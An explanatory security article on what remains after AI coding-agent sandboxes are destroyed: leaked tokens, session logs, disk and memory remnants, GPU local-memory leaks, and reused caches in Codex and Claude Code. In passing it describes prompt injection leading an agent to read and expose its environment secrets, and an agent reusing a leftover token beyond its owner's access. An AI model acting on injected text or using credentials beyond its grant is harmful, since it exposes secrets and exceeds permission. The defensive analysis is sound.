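# What Remains After an AI Agent's Sandbox Is Destroyed: Leftover Credentials and Sensitive Data

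## What does it mean to destroy an agent's sandbox?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and call outside services. Agents that write code usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment (a container or a virtual machine) that keeps mistakes and malicious code away from the rest of the computer. Many sandboxes last for only one task. An operator's software creates the sandbox, the agent works in it for minutes or hours, and the software then deletes it. During that time the agent may handle passwords, access tokens and other people's data. Some of these disappear with the sandbox. How many depends on what "destroying" the sandbox covers, which depends on how the agent is built.

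### Model, harness and sandbox

The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, calls the model, carries out its tool calls and records the results. The sandbox is where commands run, and the files, processes and settings inside it make up the agent's workspace.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex connects these parts. Each reply from the model is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. So when an agent reads a file, the file's text passes through the harness into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next reply. Because Codex resends the conversation history with each request, a password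 in one command's output is sent again with every later request until the harness shortens the history.

What gets deleted with a sandbox also depends on where the harness runs. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a post from April 2026, the company first put everything in one container, including the session log (the stored record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results), so the log was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the harness and the log out, so that a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents the ability to reconstruct a whole run from its session at any point as an advantage. This is useful, and the same redesign moved credentials away from the code that the model writes, but deleting the sandbox no longer deletes the record of what happened in it.

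Sandboxes come in three main kinds. According to the documentation of the container library libcontainer, a container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host machine. Code in a container makes system calls, or requests to the kernel, directly to the same kernel that every other container on the machine depends on. A user-space kernel such as gVisor is an ordinary program that intercepts the sandboxed code's system calls and handles them with its own reimplementation of Linux. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which have no code in common. A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed for services such as Lambda, creates microVMs using the virtualization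 support in Linux.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products from these classes in *AI Code Sandboxes*. When queried from inside the sandbox, Daytona, which uses containers, returned the host's exact kernel version string, while the three microVM products returned their own. The difference affects deletion as well as escape, because the host's kernel handles a container's files and memory directly, while a microVM's pass through a guest kernel that disappears with the machine. Little more than a block of memory and a disk image is visible to the microVM's host.

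### Where the secrets sit

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a script that imports customer records. The agent works in a fresh sandbox on a private repository, which holds the project's files and their history in the version-control system Git. It has a Git token for downloading the repository and uploading changes, a key for installing software libraries from the company's package registry, and a spreadsheet of customers that the script fails to import. After 20 minutes, the agent uploads its fix and the harness destroys the sandbox.

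By then the secrets are in several places. The registry key arrived as an environment variable, a named value that a process receives when it starts and normally passes to any process it starts. The Git token is in a file, because Git can store a token as part of the URL it fetches the repository from. The spreadsheet is also a file, and running the import script loaded the customer rows into process memory. The agent then printed the failing rows to diagnose the problem, which copied them into the model's context, outside the sandbox.

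Environment variables are an easy target for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in text that the agent reads. Anthropic writes that in its one-container design, an injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. The redesign is meant to put tokens out of reach of generated code. For Git, the system uses the token to copy the repository while the sandbox is starting, then "wires" the token into the local Git settings so that the agent can upload without handling it. Ordinary Git would keep a token stored that way as plain text in a configuration file, so making it unreadable would take a further safeguard, which Anthropic's post does not describe.

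### Isolation and cleanup

Isolation keeps workspaces that exist at the same time from reading or changing one another. Cleanup determines what passes from a workspace to whatever next uses the same disk, memory or accounts. A provider can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, two customers' microVMs may be fully separated while both are running, but one customer's next machine may still receive disk space that contains the other's readable files.

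Much of the advice on sandboxes concerns isolation, which means containing code while it runs. gVisor's developers recommend separate sandboxes for different customers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compare products on six measures, including attack surface and speed of patching, but they exclude attacks by one tenant on another. A tenant is a customer or user whose data the operator must keep separate from everyone else's.

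Cleanup requirements predate AI agents. The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the department adopted as a standard in December 1985, included a requirement called object reuse. Nothing that one user had produced could remain available, even in encrypted form, to the next user of the same storage. The National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide* traces the requirement to penetration tests from around 1969 to 1973. Testers noticed that shared computers typically did not clear a user's working memory, or "scratch space", at the end of a session, so the next user to receive that memory also received its contents. Often this happened without the next user looking for anything, but a curious or malicious user could keep obtaining scratch space and searching it.

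Designers could clear storage either when a user released it or when the system next allocated it. The National Computer Security Center accepted both options, but noted that with the second, uncleared data may stay in the pool of free storage for a long time, and the system must protect the pool until the data is cleared. It also warned about places that designers might overlook, such as processor registers, and caches that keep supplying a file after its owner has deleted it.

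The rule had limits that still matter. It did not cover laboratory attacks on the disk itself, which the Center treated in a separate guide on data remanence (data that can still be recovered after an attempt to delete it). It also worked only while the system controlled the storage. Once somebody carried a tape away, the operating system could no longer protect it, and only physical and procedural controls remained. An agent's session log on another company's servers is in much the same position as that tape.

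### The steps of a teardown

Teardown means the steps that end a sandbox and release its disk, memory and network resources. For a container they go roughly like this:

1. Stop the processes. The container manager tells them to exit and kills any that do not.
2. Unmount the file systems. The host detaches the container's disk and any shared folders.
3. Delete the writable layer. A container starts from a read-only image, and everything it writes goes into a thin layer on top. The layer goes and the image stays for the next container.
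4. Free the memory. The kernel takes back the memory of the dead processes for other uses.
5. Drop the record. The manager removes the container from its list and releases its name.

The removal code in Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, follows this outline in a slightly different order. On a forced removal, it kills the running container and allows three seconds for it to stop. It marks the container as dead and saves that to disk, so that a restart cannot start it again. Then it releases the writable layer, deletes the container's directory and removes the record.

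That routine does not overwrite the data. A separate option covers volumes, which are storage areas that exist apart from the container. If the code fails to remove the container's mounts, it logs the error, continues and still records a "destroy" event. That event is therefore fairly good evidence that the container is gone, but weaker evidence that anything attached to it was removed.

Deleting a container leaves attached resources in place by design. The Open Container Initiative's *Runtime and Lifecycle*, a common specification for software that runs containers, requires deletion to remove what was made when the container was created, and forbids removing resources the container was only using. This is sensible because a shared folder may hold someone else's work. The specification also allows operators to attach scripts that run after the container is destroyed. If one fails, the runtime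 logs a warning and continues as if it had succeeded, so a failed credential cleanup can go unnoticed unless someone checks the warnings.

A container can also take up space on the host's disk outside its writable layer. According to Docker's *Storage drivers*, this can include log files, volumes, configuration files, checkpoints and memory swapped to disk. By default, Docker keeps the configuration, including environment variables such as the registry key, in the directory it deletes when it removes the container, but volumes and swapped memory are stored elsewhere.

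### Why providers favour disposable sandboxes

Providers regard disposability as a protection, with good reason. According to Deno's *Security* page, its sandboxes for AI-generated code boot from a clean disk image, and after use Deno destroys the virtual machine and wipes the disk to prevent "lingering state".

The alternative is a long-lived machine that a script cleans between tasks. The script has to undo every change the agent made, including changes nobody foresaw, such as a background process still running or a tampered package in a cache. Rebuilding from a known image doesn't require knowing what changed. It also removes anything an attacker planted in the coding agent's workspace, provided it never spread beyond that workspace. Rebuilding helps reliability too, because when one of Anthropic's containers fails, the system can build another from a standard recipe and no engineer has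 to repair the old one.

All this protects the next task from the last one's workspace, but it gives less assurance that the last task's secrets are gone. Deno makes an exception for volumes, and "wiped" could mean that it overwrites the disk, discards an encryption key or only deletes the files. Deno also offers a dashboard where customers can trace every command and web request, and that record presumably outlasts the machine.

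### Three questions that teardown leaves open

After the coding agent's sandbox is destroyed, the company still has to ask whether anyone can read the old data on the host, whether copies exist elsewhere, and whether the credentials still work. The answers are independent. Even if the provider overwrote the whole disk, anyone who had copied the Git token could still use it. Canceling the token would block that access but leave the customer rows in the session log.

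Credentials and data also differ in what the company can do about them afterwards. Cancelling the token makes every surviving copy useless, even copies nobody knows about, though it does not undo anything a thief has already done. The company can't disable copies of the spreadsheet in the same way, and a customer's address will be as sensitive next year as it is today, so the company has to consider each copy and who can reach it.

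Residue is anything from a finished session that still exists or still works, wherever it is, and its danger depends largely on who finds it. The usual worry is the next tenant on the same hardware, who would find something only if the provider's cleanup had failed. A colleague who shares a reused environment could find a file in a common folder without any such failure. A later session of the same agent can also cause harm without an attacker, because an agent that comes across an old token may use it for a task whose owner never had that access.

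The operator's staff may be able to reach logs, disks and snapshots (saved copies of a sandbox) in their ordinary work. To find a fault in Anthropic's one-container design, engineers had to open a shell inside a container that often held user data, which Anthropic says "essentially meant we lacked the ability to debug". An intruder might use any of these routes, or might have copied the token while the sandbox was still running, in which case deleting the sandbox would not remove the intruder's copy. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who obtains an agent's tokens and uses them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

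### How a server checks a token

The Git token in the example is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. A server can check a bearer token in two ways.

Stateless checking relies on the token's own contents. The issuer writes into the token whom it is for, what it permits and when it expires, then adds a digital signature that nobody can forge without the issuer's secret key. The server accepts the token if the signature is valid and the token has not expired. Many servers can do this quickly because they don't need to look anything up in a shared database. But there is also no record to delete. If the harness obtained a one-hour token at 10:00 and destroyed the sandbox at 10:20, a stolen copy would pass the check until 11:00. To stop it sooner, the operator could have every server consult a list of cancelled tokens, though the check would then no longer be purely stateless,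 or replace the signing key, which would also invalidate every other token signed with it.

In stateful checking, the server compares the token with a stored record, so the token can be a random string. Revoking a token, which means making it invalid before it would expire, is straightforward because the operator only has to delete the record or mark it invalid. The next request then fails, perhaps after a short delay if servers have cached an earlier answer. But each request requires a lookup, and a token with no expiry date stays valid until somebody revokes it.

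The sandbox plays no part in either check. Deleting the container changes nothing at the server unless someone has built a step that cancels the token with the issuer, and none of the five teardown steps does this. If the coding agent's registry key is stateful and has no expiry date, anyone with a copy can still use it to install the company's private packages next year.

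## Can deleted data still be read from the host's disk, memory or GPU?

A server can revoke a token but not the customer spreadsheet, so it matters whether the spreadsheet's bytes are still on the host after teardown. Some of them usually are, at least for a while. Deletion removes the references a system uses to find data. Erasure, which makes the data itself unrecoverable, takes longer, so systems often skip or postpone it.

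A method that keeps deleted data from the next tenant may not keep it from the host's administrators, because the tenant can read only what the host provides, while administrators can read the whole disk. It also may not stop someone who removes the drive and examines it in a laboratory.

### What deletion does to a disk

A file system keeps an index that links each file's name to the numbered disk blocks that hold its contents. When a program deletes the spreadsheet, the file system removes the index entry and marks the blocks as free. The customer rows stay in those blocks until the file system reuses them, which could take weeks on a large, half-empty disk.

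A container's writable layer is typically a directory on the host's own disk. When the container first changes a file from the shared image, the host copies that file into the layer (copy-on-write). Deleting the directory removes many index entries at once but leaves the contents of the blocks unchanged.

The next container normally can't read those blocks, though. It can only access files through the host's file system, and any unwritten part of a new file reads as zeros. Reading the freed blocks requires access to the raw disk, which the host's administrators have but a properly configured container does not.

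Unlike a container, a virtual machine gets a whole virtual disk from the host. A customer with administrator rights inside the machine can read every block of that disk, whether or not a file uses it. Whether they can read deleted data therefore depends on what the host returns for blocks that the new machine has never written.

With thin provisioning, the host assigns physical space only when the machine writes something, and it keeps a map of the written blocks. Reading any other block returns zeros without reading the drive. The previous customer's data may still be on the drive, but the new machine has no way to address it. If the host instead assigns a fixed region of the disk, the new customer can read whatever the previous one left there, unless the host clears it first.

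### DigitalOcean in 2013

DigitalOcean, which rents out virtual servers, had this problem twice in one year. In April, after a call from a Wired reporter, the company acknowledged in *Resolved* (2013) that a new server might contain a previous user's data. It said that under 3% of servers were at risk and that every new server would now start with a blank disk.

According to DigitalOcean's December 2013 post *Transparency regarding data security*, wiping disks (which the company called scrubbing) degraded performance as its cloud got busier, and some deletions took a long time. The company therefore made scrubbing a separate option and later turned it off by default. Customers who used the website could tick a box to turn it on, but those who deleted servers through the API had to send an extra setting, and the company never emailed them about the change. At least one widely available software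 library, fog, did not send that setting.

In late December, a researcher, Jeffrey Paul, noticed that some of a previous DigitalOcean customer's data was visible, according to VentureBeat's *DigitalOcean fixes security issue for its cloud*. DigitalOcean first responded that customer data had at no time "leaked" between accounts. It reasoned that this could happen only if a user had chosen not to scrub their data, in which case the data "should be considered not sensitive". That reasoning is hard to accept, since many of those users did not know they had a choice. The Brooks Review's *So You Thought DigitalOcean Was Great?* (2013), a post on a personal blog, disputed the denial and said that people were pulling web server logs from other users' accounts. Two days after its first response, DigitalOcean called the episode "absolutely a mistake on our part".

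To fix the problem, DigitalOcean went back to scrubbing on every deletion and put a thin-provisioned layer underneath the affected disks, so that a new server could not reach old blocks. Some of its servers already used a thin format and had not had the problem. The thin layer is the sturdier fix because it still protects the next customer if a scrub fails or somebody turns scrubbing off again to save time, but it hides the old data without erasing it.

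Large providers now promise something similar. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* describes the network disks that Amazon rents out as logically empty before any use or reuse, meaning that the raw blocks contain either zeros or cryptographically pseudorandom data. A customer who tests a fresh disk and finds nonzero bytes has therefore not necessarily found somebody else's files. AWS re:Post's *Why your fresh EBS volume shows data but your snapshot doesn't* explains that unwritten blocks can return encryption artifacts or patterns from the disk controller.

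### Why overwriting is unreliable on flash

On a magnetic disk, writing to a block normally replaces what was there. The cells in a flash drive wear out with use, so the drive's controller spreads the wear by writing new data to fresh cells and erasing the old ones later. A program that overwrites a file with zeros may therefore leave the original data in cells that the program can't address.

The usual reference on erasing storage media is SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The July 2025 draft of the current revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can address 900 GB. User data may end up anywhere on the full 1,024 GB, so about 12% of the drive is out of reach at any moment, however many times the user overwrites the rest. The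 draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk in many passes (as many as 39), which adds very little protection.

The draft grades methods by the kind of attacker they defeat. "Clear" protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal interface. "Purge" and "Destroy" both make recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but "Purge" may leave the drive usable, while "Destroy" does not.

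Many drives have a built-in command that reaches all the cells, but it typically works on the whole device, which doesn't help on a host where 20 other sandboxes are using the same drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard discuss a nearly identical situation, in which one customer leaves a shared drive and the others stay. They accept partial cleaning as better than none, especially if the drive stays in the operator's possession and customers can reach it only through ordinary commands. They also warn that sensitive data may have spilled into areas that partial cleaning misses, such as failing blocks that the drive has remapped. For cloud storage, where the customer has no physical access to the drive, they write that destroying an encryption key "may be the only viable option" for a purge.

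On September 26, 2025, NIST released the final revision of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, replacing the 2014 version. According to NIST's announcement, the guidance now focuses on how an organization runs its sanitization program. For most techniques, it no longer gives its own instructions and recommends following IEEE 2883 (an industry standard for sanitizing storage), National Security Agency specifications, or another standard the organization has approved. For cryptographic erasure, however, NIST expanded its guidance on which keys may be used, how to wipe them, and when keys managed outside the drive are acceptable.

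SP 800-88 is a set of guidelines that organizations outside the US government may use voluntarily. A sandbox provider that only advertises compliance with it tells its customers little, because they also need to know whether the provider clears or purges data, and by what technique.

### Cryptographic erasure with one key per sandbox

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. For a sandbox, it would work like this:

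1. When the host creates the sandbox, it generates a random key $K$ for that sandbox alone.
2. It encrypts each block $P$ before writing it, so that the drive only ever receives $C = E_K(P)$.
3. At teardown, it destroys $K$ and leaves the encrypted blocks where they are.

Anyone who later finds $C$ has to guess the key or break the cipher. A 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible values, roughly $10^{77}$, so guessing it is infeasible. The method also works on flash, because any copies left in unreachable cells are encrypted too. It typically takes a fraction of a second, so DigitalOcean could have used it to avoid slow deletions.

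AWS encrypts the fast local drives attached to many of its virtual servers, using a separate key for each customer and each volume. A hardware module generates the key and never releases it, and AWS staff cannot access it. Stopping or terminating the server destroys the key. AWS says it also resets every block, so protection doesn't depend on encryption alone.

That protection covers a whole virtual server. A provider that runs hundreds of sandboxes on one large rented server gets this protection only when the whole server stops, unless the provider adds a separate key for each sandbox. Newer drives may make per-sandbox keys easier. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution*, describes a standard that allows every read or write command to use a different key, but notes that it is difficult to prove that all copies of a key are gone.

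Cryptographic erasure fails if a copy of the key survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it where the key may be in backups or escrow, unless the organization is confident about how those copies were stored and managed. They are also wary of software encryption, because these products typically store keys in the file system or in other places that software can read. The host also needs $K$ in memory while the sandbox runs, so destroying the key requires clearing that memory.

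Encrypting the host's entire drive with one key protects the data from a thief who removes the drive from the machine. But the operator can't destroy that key when one sandbox ends without making every other sandbox on the drive unreadable. So the key stays, and the host still decrypts the old blocks for anyone who can read them through it.

Destroying the sandbox's key also protects only the data that was encrypted with it. The draft rules out cryptographic erasure as a purge if sensitive data was on the drive before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether it was. Destroying the key also doesn't affect plaintext that has left the encrypted area, such as the failing customer rows that the coding agent printed into the session log.

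### When the host clears memory

When a program asks Linux for ordinary working memory, the kernel fills the pages (fixed-size pieces of memory) with zeros before providing them. The documentation of the setting *Allow mmapped anonymous memory to be uninitialized* describes this as normal behavior. A program can get uncleared memory only if the kernel was built with that setting enabled and the program asks for it. A Firecracker microVM runs as an ordinary process on a Linux host, so the same rule applies to its memory.

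Linux clears memory pages when it hands them out, so the next tenant should never receive the old customer rows. But by default, it doesn't have to clear the pages when the old sandbox releases them. The rows then stay in free memory until something else needs the space, as the National Computer Security Center warned about this approach.

Operators can close that gap with a Linux setting that wipes memory as soon as a program frees it, described in LKDDB's *CONFIG_INIT_ON_FREE_DEFAULT_ON*. A related setting zeroes memory on allocation, including memory that the kernel uses internally. According to the help text in *Enable heap memory zeroing on allocation by default*, this slows most workloads by less than 1% and some artificial tests by up to 7%. Ghaf, a security-focused platform, builds both settings into its host kernel on the grounds that tokens and decrypted files often exist only in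 memory (*VM Memory Zeroing and Wipe on Shutdown*).

Hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, follow similar rules. AWS's *Isolation on physical hosts* says of its virtual desktops that the hypervisor zeroes a deleted desktop's memory before giving that memory to another desktop. On the Xen hypervisor's mailing list, Keir (2010), in *RAM security*, wrote that Xen always cleared the memory of a machine that had shut down. But George Dunlap recalled in the same thread that Xen did not clear memory handed back by a machine that was still running, so sensitive data there was safe only if the machine had wiped it first. None of these rules applies if a provider keeps a used sandbox running in a warm pool and gives it to the next task, because its memory never returns to the host.

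Some processors encrypt all of a server's memory, but the key lasts too long for this to count as cryptographic erasure of a single sandbox's data. On AWS's Graviton processors, the key lasts until the host reboots or powers down, and a host might create and destroy thousands of sandboxes in that time.

### Swap files and crash dumps

Zeroing memory does not erase copies already written to disk. When a host runs short of memory, it can move pages it hasn't used recently to a swap area on the drive. *Prod host setup*, Firecracker's guidance for production hosts, recommends disabling swap or securing it, because a guest's memory can otherwise end up on storage devices. The risks described above for deleted files and flash then apply to that data too. Encrypting the swap area with a random key that the host discards at each reboot would limit the damage, but only from the next reboot.

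A crash dump is a file containing the memory of a program at the moment it failed. If the agent's import script crashed with the spreadsheet loaded, the dump could contain the customer rows, along with the registry key, since a process's environment variables are part of its memory. On Linux, a kernel-wide setting on the host determines where the file goes, and many systems use it to send dumps to a collecting program that runs outside any container. The dump then outlasts the sandbox, and the operator has to know it exists to delete it.

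### The page cache and Copy Fail

Linux also keeps copies of recently used files in memory to avoid reading them from disk again. This page cache belongs to the host's kernel, and all the containers on the machine share it. Containers started from the same image can all read the same cached copy of a file in that image, and destroying one container leaves that copy in place for the others.

A flaw called Copy Fail, which the security company Theori disclosed on April 29, 2026, allowed an ordinary program to change the cached copy of a file without changing the file on disk. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the flaw was reachable from inside its container-based sandboxes, and that on shared machines, one tenant could have altered cached content that others would see. Daytona fixed all affected machines within 12 hours of the disclosure and paused new sign-ups in the meantime.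 It found no sign in its logs that anyone had exploited the flaw, and in its tests nobody could break out to the host.

Copy Fail let attackers tamper with files but not recover deleted data. The tampering could still outlast the sandbox. An attacker could have altered the cached copy of a file, and that copy would have stayed in the host's memory after teardown until the kernel dropped it or the machine restarted. A new container could have read the altered copy even if its image on disk was clean, because the host's kernel can supply the image from memory.

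MicroVMs have an advantage here. Srnka (2026) explains in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that each E2B sandbox has its own page cache, which disappears along with its kernel. E2B had an interest in the comparison, since it competes with Daytona and published this the day after the vulnerability was disclosed, but Daytona's own account supports the point about shared kernels.

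### Leftover data in GPUs

Few coding agents need a graphics processor (GPU) in their sandbox, but their models usually run on one. When the agent printed the customer rows into its model's context, a GPU processed them.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear a small, fast region called local memory between one user's program and the next. The security firm tested this with two programs. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known number. The other, running as a different user or in a different container, repeatedly read local memory without writing to it first and checked for that number. The reading program could be under ten lines long and needed no special privileges.

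Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google separately observed it on some from Imagination. Nvidia and Arm said that their devices were not affected, and the Intel device tested returned only zeros. (The Arm devices did return some other values, which Arm put down to something other than a leak.)

The researchers then used the flaw to eavesdrop on a chatbot. On a large AMD card, they recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a program, or about 181 MB for each query to a model with 7 billion parameters. This was far less than the whole computation, but it was enough to identify which public model the victim was running, so they could download its weights. They then captured the input to the model's last layer, which was only about 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory. With that input and the weights, they could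 compute the last step themselves and read the reply almost word for word. For simplicity, they had replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more typical version. They say a more complex attack would have worked without the change.

The attacker had to be on the same machine, reading the GPU's local memory while the victim's model was running. LeftoverLocals was therefore mainly a failure of isolation between live sessions, and an attacker who arrived an hour after a busy GPU had moved on to other work could recover little. The leak was caused by a missing cleanup step, but adding one did not always prevent it. An open-source driver for AMD's GPUs wiped local memory after each program by running a second program, so an attacker's program could get into the queue between the two and read the data first.

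When Trail of Bits published its finding in January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the M2 still appeared to leak. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, Imagination had released a fix, and AMD was still investigating what to do. For anyone running models on hardware of that age, it's worth checking the vendor's current security bulletins. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were less exposed because they rarely let customers share a GPU without partitioning it, but it had no conclusive evidence. The finding doesn't cover a GPU's main memory, which is thousands of times larger and holds the model's weights and much of its working data. Earlier academic work found Nvidia GPUs leaking data between processes through several regions of memory.

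### How much a lack of reported cases would show

Neither the DigitalOcean nor the Daytona incident is an example of one customer recovering another's deleted data from a commercial agent sandbox. DigitalOcean rented out general-purpose servers, and Daytona's incident involved tampering with cached files. A provider with no such incident on record may be erasing data well, or nobody may have checked. To find leftover data, a customer would have to read raw storage or memory on purpose and recognize what was in it. The victim would probably never find out. Trail of Bits notes that GPUs keep no log of programs reading leftover memory. DigitalOcean's problem came back within nine months of the first fix, and the company didn't announce it before an outsider looked.

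On a host that uses thin-provisioned disks and a standard Linux kernel, the next tenant sees zeros by default instead of the deleted data, and could read that data only through a configuration mistake or a new flaw. These defaults protect much less against the operator's staff, or an intruder with the same access, who can read freed blocks and swap files directly. Encrypting each sandbox's data with a separate key would protect against them too, provided that the provider destroys the key when the sandbox ends.

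## What carries over when an environment is reused instead of rebuilt?

Zeroed memory and blank disks protect the next task only if it starts with new memory and a new disk. To save time, many platforms instead start it in an environment that an earlier task or a setup script has already used. The next task can then find any files left there by listing a directory.

### Why platforms reuse environments

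Starting a sandbox and preparing it for work both take time. According to Kubernetes (2026), the project behind a common system for running containers, starting a new pod (a small group of containers that run together) adds about a second. A user who returns to an idle agent has to wait that long, though the delay hardly matters when a company updates a web service. Load makes the delay worse. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *TRENV-X* that, during container creation, a private network took between 80 milliseconds and 10 seconds to set up, and a root file system took up to 800 milliseconds.

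Installing a project's software can be slow. In the forum thread *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a developer reports that setup for one project often takes 13 minutes or more on Codex, even when the task is to change a few lines. Few users would accept that wait for every task, so platforms look for ways to do some of the setup once and reuse the result.

### Warm pools

A warm pool is a set of environments prepared in advance so that new tasks start quickly. In the Kubernetes version, a program that needs a sandbox submits a claim and receives a pod that is already running. The pool then refills with new pods. If no task has used a pod before, nothing carries over from anyone else. Other pools take used environments back, clean them and hand them out again. Providers may call both kinds "warm pools", so a customer has to ask which kind they run.

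Even a pod that serves only one task can leave a record behind. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, when an agent sandbox expires, Kubernetes always deletes the pod but by default keeps the Sandbox object, the record that describes it. Kubernetes clears the object's live status fields but presumably keeps the rest, so a key stored as plain text in the sandbox's configuration would outlast the pod.

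### Serverless functions

On a serverless platform, a customer uploads a function and the provider finds a machine to run each call. According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, Lambda never gives an environment to another customer or to another version of the function, but it can reuse the environment for later calls to the same version. When it does, files in the temporary directory `/tmp` and anything the function's process keeps in memory remain, possibly for hours. AWS encrypts `/tmp` on the drive, but the next call can still read it because it runs in the same environment. Alestic's *Persistence Of The AWS Lambda Environment Between Function Invocations* (2014) sent shell commands to a Lambda function and showed that files from one call could turn up in a later one.

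If a company sells a coding agent and runs all its users' code in one Lambda function, AWS treats them all as one customer. A call for one user may therefore arrive in an environment where another user's spreadsheet is still in `/tmp`. AWS advises developers not to keep user data, or anything else with security implications, in the environment. Developers can follow that advice in their own code, but they can't be sure that an agent will when it writes new code.

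On November 19, 2025, AWS (2025) announced a tenant isolation mode for Lambda. A company using it attaches a user identifier to each call, and Lambda runs the call only in environments created for that user. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, the mode costs extra and causes more slow starts, and a company can turn it on only when it creates a function. One user's successive tasks can still share an environment. All users' calls also run with the same permissions, so separating their files does not limit what someone could do with a credential taken from one of those environments.

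### Build runners

Build runners are machines that compile and test code each time a developer changes it. Their operators dealt with reuse before coding agents existed. GitHub gives each job on the runners it hosts a new virtual machine, except on single-CPU runners, which are containers on a shared virtual machine.

Companies can also run GitHub jobs on their own machines. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023), a security researcher's write-up, warns that a runner installed there with the default steps stays in place and takes one job after another. Files and tools from one job remain for the next unless a script removes them. The write-up adds that many users never change a default, especially when no prominent warning tells them to. DigitalOcean had the same problem with optional scrubbing.

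The alternative is a runner that accepts a single job. The energy company Equinor prefers these in its internal guidance, *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*, but still asks each job to clean up after itself. A single-job runner is only a program that exits after one job, so separate software has to delete the machine, as the runner vendor Tenki explains. GitHub warns that anyone who starts such runners on reused hardware still needs a way to give each one a clean environment. A clean machine also has to download every dependency again.

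### Codex's setup phase and cache

OpenAI's Codex has a cloud version that tries to get both speed and clean secrets by splitting a task into two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the customer's setup script runs first, with network access and with any secrets the customer has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the customer allows internet access. This is a good order, since the agent begins reading untrusted text only after the secrets have gone. (Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task.)

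According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex copies the repository, runs the setup script and caches the resulting container state for up to 12 hours. When a later task starts from that cached state, Codex switches to the branch the task needs and runs an optional maintenance script, for example to update dependencies. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the cache.

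Suppose the company with the customer spreadsheet moves its coding agent to Codex and stores its registry key as a secret. The package manager reads the key from a configuration file.

1. The setup script writes the key to that file and installs the company's private libraries.
2. OpenAI removes the secret. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a member of OpenAI's user operations team explains that Codex passes secrets in a short-lived file and deletes it right after setup. The configuration file is a second copy, which the script made.
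3. Codex saves the container state, including the configuration file.
4. The agent starts and can read the file like any other. Without internet access it can't use the key, but it could print the key into the session log or include it in a code change.
5. A few hours later, a colleague starts a task in the same environment. The new container comes from the same cache and holds the same key, even if the colleague has no access to the registry.

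Even if Codex destroyed each of these containers promptly, the key would still be in the next one. When the cache expires, the setup script runs again and writes the key again.

This sequence is inferred from OpenAI's documentation, not from a test. OpenAI might search the container for secrets before saving it, although its documentation doesn't mention this. OpenAI's advice to customers is decent evidence that files from the setup phase reach the agent. It says that variables exported in the setup script don't carry over, and suggests writing them to `~/.bashrc`, a file in the home directory, if the agent needs them. People also have reasons to put keys in files. The developer who started the forum thread wanted to add a GitHub token to Git's global settings so that the setup script could download private code. OpenAI's team suggested running those Git commands inside the setup script,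 and didn't mention undoing them afterwards.

The simplest fix is for the setup script to delete the configuration file as its last step, before Codex saves anything. But if OpenAI gives secrets only to setup scripts, as it states, then a maintenance script that updates private libraries has no key unless somebody left one on disk.

Codex automatically discards the cache when a customer changes the setup script, the maintenance script, the environment variables or the secrets. Replacing the registry key in Codex's settings therefore also discards the containers that hold the old key. Users can also clear the cache manually with a "Reset cache" button, which affects everyone who uses the environment. OpenAI does not list a change in who may use the environment as a trigger, so a new colleague could presumably start from a cache created before they had access.

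### How other coding agents handle setup

According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each Claude Code cloud session gets a new virtual machine that starts from a copy of the disk saved after the setup script ran. Files that the script wrote therefore carry over to new sessions, for about seven days. Running processes don't carry over, nor do packages that the agent installs during a session.

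Anthropic offers no secrets store for these environments and warns customers not to put credentials in them, because anyone who uses an environment can read its variables and setup script. A customer who ignores the warning would be worse off than on Codex in one respect. Anthropic rebuilds the saved disk early if the customer changes the setup script or the permitted network hosts, but it doesn't list changes to environment variables as a reason for an early rebuild. If a setup script copied a key from a variable into a file, the old key could stay on the saved disk for most of a week after the customer replaced it.

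Cursor, another coding agent, may handle secrets in the opposite way from Codex. In *Support Secrets in Cloud Agent Environment Setup Script*, a user reports that a token for private packages was missing during setup but available to the agent afterwards. That would keep the token out of anything saved at the end of setup, but it would also let the agent read the token throughout the task.

### How TrEnv-X cleans a used container

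Codex and Claude Code save an environment before the agent uses it. TrEnv-X, a research system built by Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, instead reuses containers after a function has run in them, and can do so for a different function. Repurposing a container this way typically takes less than 10 milliseconds.

When a function finishes, TrEnv-X kills its processes and forcibly closes open network connections. The kernel zeroes the processes' memory before reusing it. TrEnv-X also deletes every file in the container's writable layer and remounts the file system to flush stale cached entries, then swaps the old function's libraries for the new one's. It replaces some kernel objects, such as the one that gives a container its own list of processes, because creating new ones takes under a millisecond.

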